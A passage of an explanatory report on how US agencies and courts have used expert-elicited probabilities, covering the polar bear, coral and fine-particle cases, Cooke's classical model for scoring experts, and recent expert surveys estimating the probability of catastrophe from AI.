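Nearly a dozen lawsuits followed. The Center for Biological Diversity, whose 2005 petition had started the process, argued that the bear was already endangered. Alaska, hunting organisations and other groups argued that it was not even threatened. These challengers criticised the network because it relied on one polar bear expert and was still preliminary. They also criticised a simpler USGS model, which assumed that the number of bears per square kilometre of ice would stay constant. USGS itself had called this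 assumption "almost certainly not valid".

In June 2011 the District Court rejected the challenge. It held that the Service had to use the best available science, even if imperfect, and that the challengers had not identified anything better. Under this standard, an agency may not ignore better evidence, but it can act before good evidence exists. The court also noted that the Service had acknowledged the models' weaknesses and limited its reliance on them. The law had not required the Service to commission population models.

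The challengers appealed to the D.C. Circuit, arguing that the Service had relied on defective models. Yet they also quoted USGS's complaint that the Service had not relied on the models enough. The court called this self-contradictory and upheld the listing in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing* (2013). It held that the Service had explained the models' limits and that the models were not central to the decision. At oral argument, the challengers' lawyer had conceded that they did not claim the Service had failed to use the best data.

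The ruling is therefore a narrow precedent for elicited evidence. It allows an agency to use one expert's probabilities to support a conclusion it reached by other means. The judges did not have to decide whether those probabilities alone could have justified the listing.

Lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented some of the challengers, objected that the courts had scrutinised the science too little. Hopper (2011), in *Polar bear listing upheld*, argued that the trial judge should have applied independent judgment to the disputed facts. After the appeal, Schiff (2013), in *DC Circuit upholds polar bear listing*, wrote that he was disappointed but not surprised, because courts give the Service "tremendous deference" on technical questions.

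*Evaluating and ranking threats to the long-term persistence of polar bears* describes an update of the Bayesian network with new information on ice loss and on how the bears had responded. A later U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service assessment also used a Bayesian network for its projections.

### Corals and seals

The National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles most ocean species, consulted more experts when it considered protecting 82 species of coral. In 2011 a team of seven federal scientists assessed how likely each species was to decline by 2100 to a point where extinction would be extremely likely. Each scientist spread points over eight categories, from less than a 1 per cent chance to more than 99 per cent, so the record showed how uncertain each of them was and where they disagreed. The agency proposed listing 66 of the species in 2012 but listed only 20 in 2014, after public comment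 and further review of the evidence.

According to Holland & Hart, a law firm, agencies have adapted their procedures case by case to species threatened by climate change, including the bearded seal and the wolverine. The seal listing also relied on a long-range forecast. A trial judge in Alaska struck down the listing in 2014, partly because the Fisheries Service could not quantify the risk of extinction. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision, holding that the Act did not require such precision. An agency can thus defend a listing without an elicited probability, which reduces its incentive to pay for an elicitation.

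### What courts ask of technical evidence

Both courts in the polar bear litigation applied the test that governs most challenges to federal rules, under which a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have considered the relevant factors and drawn a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It loses if it ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges defer most when the agency is making predictions in its own technical field.

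This deference has limits, because an agency must explain the assumptions behind a model and defend them when challenged. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the polar bear rule with two earlier cases in which an agency had not explained why its models' shortcomings did not undermine its rules. The District Court likewise distinguished a 2008 snowmobile case, in which it had rejected a noise model that conflicted with recorded noise levels and was the agency's only basis for its plan. An elicited forecast is similarly vulnerable if it conflicts with measurements and nothing else supports the rule.

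Disagreement among experts does not by itself invalidate a rule. In its 1980 review of EPA's lead standard, the D.C. Circuit wrote that disagreement is inevitable at the frontiers of science and that it was not the court's job to resolve it. An agency could probably defend a rule based on a divided panel if it explained how it had used the panel's answers. By the same reasoning, a court might accept either an arithmetic or a geometric mean of the estimates, even where the choice changes the result by a factor of ten or more. The agency would have to give reasons for its choice, and challengers could quote its peer reviewers' objections from the record.

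In 1981 the same court upheld EPA's revised ozone standard in *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle*. EPA had set the limit at 0.12 parts per million after finding harm to sensitive people at 0.15 to 0.25. Industry called the limit too strict, and environmental groups called it too lax. The court found enough evidence for EPA's choice and held that the agency could not consider cost. It also found that EPA broke the law by not making the proposed standard available to its Science Advisory Board, but judged the error too minor to overturn the rule.

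EPA first experimented with probability encoding during that review of the ozone standard, but the encoding does not seem to have been an issue in the case. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NAAQS for Lead and Ozone* (1981) does not include it among the disputes it describes, and EPA's task force later said that the encoding had not been the basis for a regulatory decision. The 1981 ruling is therefore a precedent for deference to EPA's reading of health studies, but probably not for elicitation itself.

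### What changed in 2024

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, but the ruling does not require them to make their own scientific predictions.

The polar bear case shows where the line between legal interpretation and scientific judgment might fall. In November 2010 the District Court, applying *Chevron*, found "in danger of extinction" ambiguous and sent the rule back for the Service to interpret the phrase. The Service did so the next month, and the court accepted its interpretation in 2011. Today the court would have to choose the best reading itself, but it would still defer to the Service on how likely bears are to disappear from Hudson Bay by 2050.

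The challengers also argued that "likely" required the Service to show a 67 to 90 per cent probability, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, defines the word that way. The D.C. Circuit held that the Service had used the word in its ordinary sense and did not have to define it. Since *Loper Bright*, courts have had the final say on how probable an outcome must be to count as "likely", so a precise elicited probability could weaken an agency's case if it fell just short of the level a court chose.

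### The 2026 ruling on fine particles

The D.C. Circuit applied the new approach on 26 June 2026 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a case about EPA's annual limit on fine particles. EPA had kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2020, then lowered it to 9 in 2024 under a new administration. Industry groups and several states sued. After another change of administration, EPA itself asked the court to strike the rule down, but the court refused.

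The judges decided the legal questions by their own reading of the Clean Air Act. They held that EPA could revise a standard before its regular five-year review without first doing a "thorough review", and that it could not consider cost, even when deciding whether to begin a revision. On the science, they deferred to the official who had issued the rule. Under the standard of review in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw), the court gives "an extreme degree of deference" to an agency evaluating scientific data within its expertise.

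The two EPA decisions show how much that deference allows. In 2020 the agency's head looked at the average pollution level across the main American studies, 13.5 micrograms, and concluded that a limit of 12 was low enough. His successor looked at the lowest average level in any key study, 9.3 micrograms, and set the limit just below it, at 9. He also had newer studies and the unanimous advice of EPA's outside scientific committee that 12 was too high. The court found his explanation adequate but did not say that 9 was the only defensible limit.

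EPA's change of position did not weaken the rule, because the court judged the reasons and evidence the agency gave in 2024. EPA's new objections were mainly legal, about its authority and cost, so the court never had to choose between two official views of the science. The case did not involve elicited probabilities, but it shows that courts can still defer strongly to an agency's scientific judgment after *Loper Bright*, at least where Congress has assigned the decision to the agency's "judgment". The Clean Air Act does this, but the definition of a threatened species does not contain that word.

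### Why the rules for trial witnesses do not apply

These cases differ from trials where experts testify. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* ruling, a federal trial judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear. The judge may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, and whether specialists generally accept it.

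A court reviewing a rule usually hears no witnesses. It reads the agency's record and decides whether the agency's reasoning is coherent. In the 1980 lead case, the industry objected that EPA had not allowed cross-examination, and the court answered that the Clean Air Act did not require it. Amstrup's probabilities had no known error rate, and a trial judge might have excluded them from a damages suit, but the Service could still cite them in a rule.

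The planned licensing hearings on Yucca Mountain, where Nevada could have challenged the volcanologists' assumptions, would have been more like a trial.

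## How elicited probabilities have held up when checked

Neither the courts nor EPA's peer reviewers had to decide whether the experts' probabilities were accurate. The most direct test of accuracy is to include seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know, in the elicitation. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to score experts on such questions. He called it the classical model because it resembles a classical statistical test.

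### How the classical model scores an expert

Seed questions should come from the experts' own field and resemble the questions the agency cares about. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe a panel that forecast rents for an investment firm's properties, with published office rents in large Dutch cities as its seeds. They also report that scores on almanac questions do not predict how well experts judge quantities in their own field, which supports Brothers's doubts about the almanac quiz in the NRC's pipe-break study.

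For each seed, an expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges, and a well-calibrated expert should find about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values in them. The calibration score starts from a statistic that measures how far the actual shares depart from those:

T = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of seeds, *s*ᵢ is the share of true values that fell in range *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the expected share. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts look it up in a table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

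Suppose an expert answers ten seeds and the true values fall 3, 3, 3 and 1 times in the four ranges. Then

T = 20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)]
= 20 × [0.538 − 0.122 − 0.122 + 0.069] ≈ 7.3,

which gives a score of about 0.06. Four of the ten true values fell outside the expert's 90 per cent intervals, where one would be normal, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about 6 per cent of the time. If six had fallen outside, three at each end, the score would be about 0.002. The chi-square table is only approximate for so few seeds.

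An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score. This measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over a span covering all the panel's answers. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90 per cent intervals.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. If the expert above has an information score of 2, the product is about 0.13. A colleague with a calibration score of 0.55 and an information score of 1 has a product of 0.55, so the first expert receives 19 per cent of the total weight and the colleague 81 per cent. Calibration mostly determines the weights, because calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands and information scores only by small factors.

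Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seeds, a step called optimisation. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. According to Cooke and Goossens, a single expert received all the weight in 15 of the first 45 studies.

### Most experts fail, but most panels do not

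The newest validation study, *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025), covers 530 experts in 49 studies. Only 27 per cent of the experts scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy. If all had been well calibrated, about 95 per cent would have. The main fault was overconfidence, since far too many true values fell in the tails of the experts' distributions.

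In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the best expert in a panel generally scored at least 10,000 times higher than the worst, and that most panels had one or two members who passed. They tested whether the gaps between experts were luck by shuffling the answers to each question among the panel members, 1,000 times for each study. If the experts were equally skilled, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 per cent of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

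Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights hides much of their individual overconfidence, because the average is wider than most of the individual distributions. The equal-weight combination scored 0.05 or less in only seven of the first 45 studies.

A recent criticism is that the test is too harsh because it assumes that the seeds are independent, while analysts often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo 2026) gives the example of a panel on political violence, where eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would make every expert wrong on many seeds at once. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the seeds shared a cause.

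Most experts still score below 0.05 after the correction for dependence among the seeds. In the political violence study, the 21 seeds were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and only one of the 15 experts came near 0.05 after the adjustment. Across 45 published studies, 75 per cent of experts scored below 0.05, and 53 per cent still did when each set of seeds was assumed to be equivalent to half as many independent ones. Shared causes might also inflate the shuffling result, since one lucky guess about the common cause improves many answers together.

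### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Weighting experts by performance gives a better-calibrated combined distribution than weighting them equally on the seed questions used to set the weights. Rongen and colleagues found an average calibration score of 0.32 with equal weights, 0.40 with performance weights and 0.55 with optimised performance weights. This is a weak test, since any method tends to look good on the data used to tune it.

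A fairer test sets the weights on some seeds and scores the result on others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, set the weights on about 80 per cent of each panel's seeds and repeated this for every possible choice of seeds, which gives 45 combinations for a panel with ten. Performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Performance weights averaged worse on calibration alone, at 0.43 against 0.54, so their advantage came from narrower ranges.

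Cooke and colleagues regard the loss of calibration as modest, and both figures are close to 0.5, the average for a perfectly calibrated expert. But regulators may not want a method that narrows the range and slightly lowers calibration. Agencies commission elicitations largely because the existing margins of error are too narrow.

The decision theorist Robert Clemen had asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) how well performance weights predict new data. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing seed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke split the seeds of 13 larger studies in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

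Cooke also argued that Clemen's procedure is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, each deserves half the weight, so the combined forecast is 50 per cent. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined chance of tails becomes

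0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32,

and the analyst then tests this forecast on the tail just removed. Every removal tilts the weights towards whoever was wrong about the missing seed. The objection is sound, but it does not show how much of Clemen's weaker result the bias explains. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, used the same procedure and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, then none in 40. Colson and Cooke questioned those figures because they differed from the output of the standard software.

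Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to answer each question honestly. The model's scoring rule rewards honesty only over a long series of questions. Cooke defended this with an example of two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50 per cent and always rains on the others. A common rule that scores each day separately gives the second forecaster a higher score, 0.835 to 0.665, although that forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. The second forecaster is also more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a risk assessment needs the first because it multiplies the probabilities together.

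Cooke co-wrote most of the favourable studies, including the newest, so Calleo's simulations are a useful outside check. They used eight simulated experts, some miscalibrated, and tested the weights on 40 new questions. Performance weights without optimisation reduced the error by about 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. Optimised weights, the standard choice, reduced it little or not at all.

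Clemen and Winkler's finding that simple averages perform quite well also has recent support. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, calls the equal-weight average "difficult to outperform in practice".

When analysts need a single best estimate, how they combine the experts' answers matters more than how they weight the experts. In an elicitation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when analysts pooled the full distributions and took the median, the result was close to 200 whether they weighted the experts equally or by performance. Across 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians typically produced 1.46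 times the error of pooling with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error of pooling with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling, which can be done without seed questions.

### The joint NRC and European panels

In the 1990s the NRC and the European Union ran joint panels on what happens after radioactive material escapes from a reactor. The experts answered seed questions, but the sponsors gave them all equal weight. Cooke and Goossens explain that they had chosen the panels to represent different groups equally, and equal weights preserved that balance, a goal they call "political consensus".

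Cooke and Goossens could use the seed questions to score each panel with equal weights and with performance weights. The table shows the calibration score of the combined distribution, calculated on the same seed questions that set the performance weights.

| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
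| Fallout settling in dry weather | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Fallout washed down by rain | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Transfer through farm animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The equal-weight combination failed in seven of the 45 early studies, including three of these seven panels. Averaging does not reliably correct overconfidence, and nobody would have detected these failures without the seed questions. Performance weights could not help the soil panel because every expert scored badly. Cooke and Goossens found no explanation for the poor scores in the data and attributed them to a small panel and bad luck.

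The table overstates how well performance weights do. When Cooke set the weights using half of the rain panel's seed questions and tested them on the other half, equal weights did better, and they still did better when he swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in both tests for the plume and the dose inside the body.

In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, Cooke said that the European Union's guide to his method grew out of this nuclear work.

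### Why US rules have rested on equal weights

In the reactor, pipe-break, volcano, particle and nicotine cases, the NRC, DOE and FDA weighted their experts equally, and EPA mostly reported each expert separately. None of these agencies weighted experts by their answers to seed questions.

Other federal work did use seeds. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke 2016) lists studies for the CDC on public health tracking, for EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on invasive species in the Great Lakes, and for EPA and the University of Maryland on removing nitrogen from the Chesapeake Bay watershed. It does not link any of them to a federal rule. In the study of what invasive species cost the Great Lakes, the equal-weight combination had a calibration score of 0.04 and the performance-weighted combination 0.93. Both scores were calculated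 on the same seeds that set the performance weights.

EPA found it difficult to devise a seed question on fine particles, but it could probably have done so. A project by Harvard University and the government of Kuwait asked experts seed questions about fine particles in 2004 and 2005, while EPA was planning its full study. The particle panel in Cooke and Goossens's database, presumably the same one, had six experts and twelve seed questions. In that panel, equal weights scored slightly higher on calibration than performance-based weights, 0.65 against 0.58. Seed questions might therefore not have changed EPA's combined result, but they would have shown whether its experts were overconfident.

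The other obstacles are as much institutional as scientific. EPA's peer reviewers were sceptical of performance weights, although according to a later National Academies report on the social cost of carbon, these weights usually outperform a simple average. Optimising the weights can also base a panel's whole result on one expert's answers. An agency that recruited twelve specialists and then used the answers of one would have to defend that choice in the rulemaking record, and the polar bear litigation shows how readily challengers attack reliance on a single expert. An agency can avoid this problem by publishing the experts' scores but weighting their answers equally.

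### Why seeds cannot confirm a one-in-a-million probability

Seed questions test experts' skill on questions that are close to the real one but answerable. The studies above show how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. They rarely show how well it predicts performance on the quantity the agency wanted, because that quantity is rarely observed. The Dutch rent panel is an exception, since the analysts could collect the actual rents a year later.

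The gap is widest for rare events. The calibration score depends only on which of the four ranges each true value falls in, so the most extreme judgment it tests is a one-in-twenty chance. Two experts who give the same three percentiles get the same score, even if one thinks an extreme outcome beyond the 95th percentile is a thousand times more likely than the other does.

Operating records are too short to check elicited probabilities of very rare events. Suppose reactors have run for 10,000 reactor-years without a large pipe break. If such breaks happen once in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of a clean record is about 90 per cent. If they happen once in a billion, it is 99.999 per cent. The record would therefore be weak evidence for choosing between two estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000. To rule out a frequency above one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, engineers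 would need about three million reactor-years without a break, or 30,000 years of operation by 100 reactors. Pooling forecasts of different rare events would not solve the problem, because analysts would need about three million separate one-in-a-million forecasts.

Seed questions, which have known answers, can show that an expert's ranges for leaks or crack growth are too narrow, and there is little reason to trust that expert's ranges more for breaks nobody has seen. A good score on these questions is weaker evidence for a rare-event estimate than a bad score is against it, because the expert still has to extrapolate beyond the questions that can be checked.

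Cooke and Goossens say their method suits a question only if relevant theories and measurements exist and those measurements can supply the seeds. They advise the analyst to settle for a lesser goal, such as surveying what the experts believe, if nobody can find seeds that the decision makers accept as relevant.

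## Probabilities of AI catastrophe: what has been elicited

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so seed questions cannot confirm an estimate of the probability that one will. In autumn 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)* ("P(doom)" is short for "probability of doom"), mocked such figures as numbers that people make up when a question has too many strands to follow. Hubinger's figure is expert judgment given without a formal procedure. Since 2022 several research groups have put fixed questions about AI catastrophe to panels of specialists and forecasters, and the answers range from about one in 10,000 to one in five. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions.

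### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the first large exercise, a tournament held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They explained and debated their forecasts and could revise them. In the final forecasts, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent.

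The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved far towards the other. The institute defined the event as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's economy or population below a stated level for a million years. That definition is precise enough for someone who knew the future to judge, but nobody else will ever be able to check whether a collapse lasted a million years.

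In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", within 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 14.4 per cent. A minority gave very high answers, so the mean overstates how worried the typical researcher was. An agency calculating expected harm would still have a reason to prefer the mean, as with the pipe-break estimates.

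The wording also changed the answers. Another version of the question covered the same outcome, but only if it came about because humans could not control advanced AI. Its median was 10 per cent, twice that of the broader version, even though it described a narrower event.

A Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public produced a much larger effect. When people answered in per cent, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. An institute researcher expected specialists and superforecasters to be less susceptible to this effect, but acknowledged that there was very little research on how people forecast low probabilities.

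### The 272-expert Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 specialists from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed every round. Participants had to have worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantive contributions to the field. The team invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part, and recruited others through professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

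The panel considered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming nobody takes additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and again assuming governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

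Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent level of harm in another area, such as infrastructure, the environment, human rights, privacy or democracy. The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval for the mean | With pragmatic measures |
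|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

The intervals show how much the mean might change with another sample of similar experts, not how far the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues reported that disagreement was greatest over the probability of catastrophe.

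Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one would do so by 2030 would be at least 90 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warned against this reading because the outcomes are probably correlated and the panel never judged them together. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would fit both of the first two rows.

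The threshold is the study's weakest point. It equates a million deaths with $100 billion in losses, which implies a value of $100,000 per death, roughly a hundredth of what federal agencies usually assume. Hurricane Katrina's damage alone exceeded the monetary threshold. An expert who gave a 20 per cent probability may have had in mind either a pandemic or a year of very large losses from online fraud. The scale also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is above "severe" but below "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledged both the gap and the uneven comparisons between kinds of harm.

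The second scenario is vaguer still. The team deliberately left "pragmatic" undefined and accepted that experts may have imagined different policies. The lower figures show that the panel expected precautions to help, but they don't show which ones.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that answers new questions each month. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes of two sizes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

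The larger event was a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
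|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference is about twelvefold for 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' figures without either assumption were 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050.

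The smaller event was AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put its probability at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. Superforecasters gave the highest estimate, although they are usually sceptical about extinction. Respondents most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

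The questions are more precise than those in the Delphi study, but "caused by AI" remains hard to define. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others regarded dangers such as war and natural pandemics as largely separate from AI. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same war and disagree about whether it counted as caused by AI.

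The panel's managers have also had trouble with wording. In the first wave, they asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each progress scenario best matched the world. They then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the probability of that scenario. But predicting that 23 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario is different from giving it a 23 per cent chance of happening. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

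### The same word for different events

The table sets out what each group counted.

| Study | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind | To late 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk (mean) |
| Expert panel, smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
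| Expert panel, larger event | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | To 2030 | 0.3% (median expert) |
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | To 2030 | 0.01 to 0.35%, depending on the group |
| 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (median), 14.4% (mean) |
| 22-person collaboration | Extinction or permanent collapse | To 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (worried group) |

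For the years to 2030, the Delphi panel's highest figure is about 70 times the expert panel's. The two groups judged very different events, since 10 per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people. The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a few high answers can raise, while the expert panel's is a median. The figures cannot be converted into each other without each expert's probabilities for a series of death tolls.

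The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62 and 70 per cent probabilities that it would happen at all gives roughly 16 to 18 per cent by that year. Any single AI disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet this lower threshold, so such a disaster cannot be more likely than the smaller event. Yet the Delphi panel gave 21.5 per cent to one category of risk alone, over a slightly shorter period. The panel may have been more worried, or its members may have been counting losses spread over many incidents and harms such as the collapse of democracy. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

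Saeri and colleagues described their results as within an order of magnitude of forecasts on public platforms, citing a question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That is a very weak check on a probability of 15 per cent, since any forecast from 1.5 to 100 per cent would pass.

Press coverage simplified the threshold further. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that AI had a one-in-five chance of acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The experts' one-in-five estimate also covered financial losses without any deaths.

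### A panel on policy measures

RAND, a research organisation, used the same method to assess legal and policy measures instead. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to judge how desirable and feasible 11 categories of measures were, over three rounds in January and February 2025. The panel preferred incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions came last. Over the rounds, the panelists grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

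The Delphi panel, by contrast, gave governments and regulators a share of the primary responsibility for nearly every risk. The two results are compatible, because people can think that governments should act and doubt that they will. But the RAND study does not estimate the probability of catastrophe or how much any measure would reduce it. Its panel considered comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and members of EPA's Science Advisory Board attached very different probabilities to words like "unlikely."

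### Splitting a harm into steps

Other researchers have begun to apply the step-by-step method of reactor risk assessment to AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each pathway, using structured elicitation where data are missing. The paper criticises published assessments for mostly stopping at what AI models can do, because a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and gives little indication of how many people will be hurt.

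Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each try once a year to black out a city. On average a group has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into the utility's network, then a 5 per cent chance of reaching the control system, then a 20 per cent chance of causing a blackout. The expected number of blackouts is

50 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.05 a year,

or one in twenty years. Experts can then judge how far an AI system would raise each figure. If it tripled the first and doubled the second, the result would be 0.3 a year.

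But the steps may not be independent. Suppose five of the groups always break in and then reach the control system half the time, while the other 45 always fail. The average for each step is unchanged, but the expected number of blackouts is 5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 a year, ten times as many. NUREG-1150's analysts faced a similar problem with hot cores and hydrogen. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI tends to overlook such dependence.

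Researchers at SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine attack scenarios and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their success at each step and the damage. Human experts in a Delphi study supplied some of the estimates, and language models simulating experts supplied others. Both groups started from AI systems' scores on tests of hacking skill, and the researchers combined the estimates by repeated random sampling.

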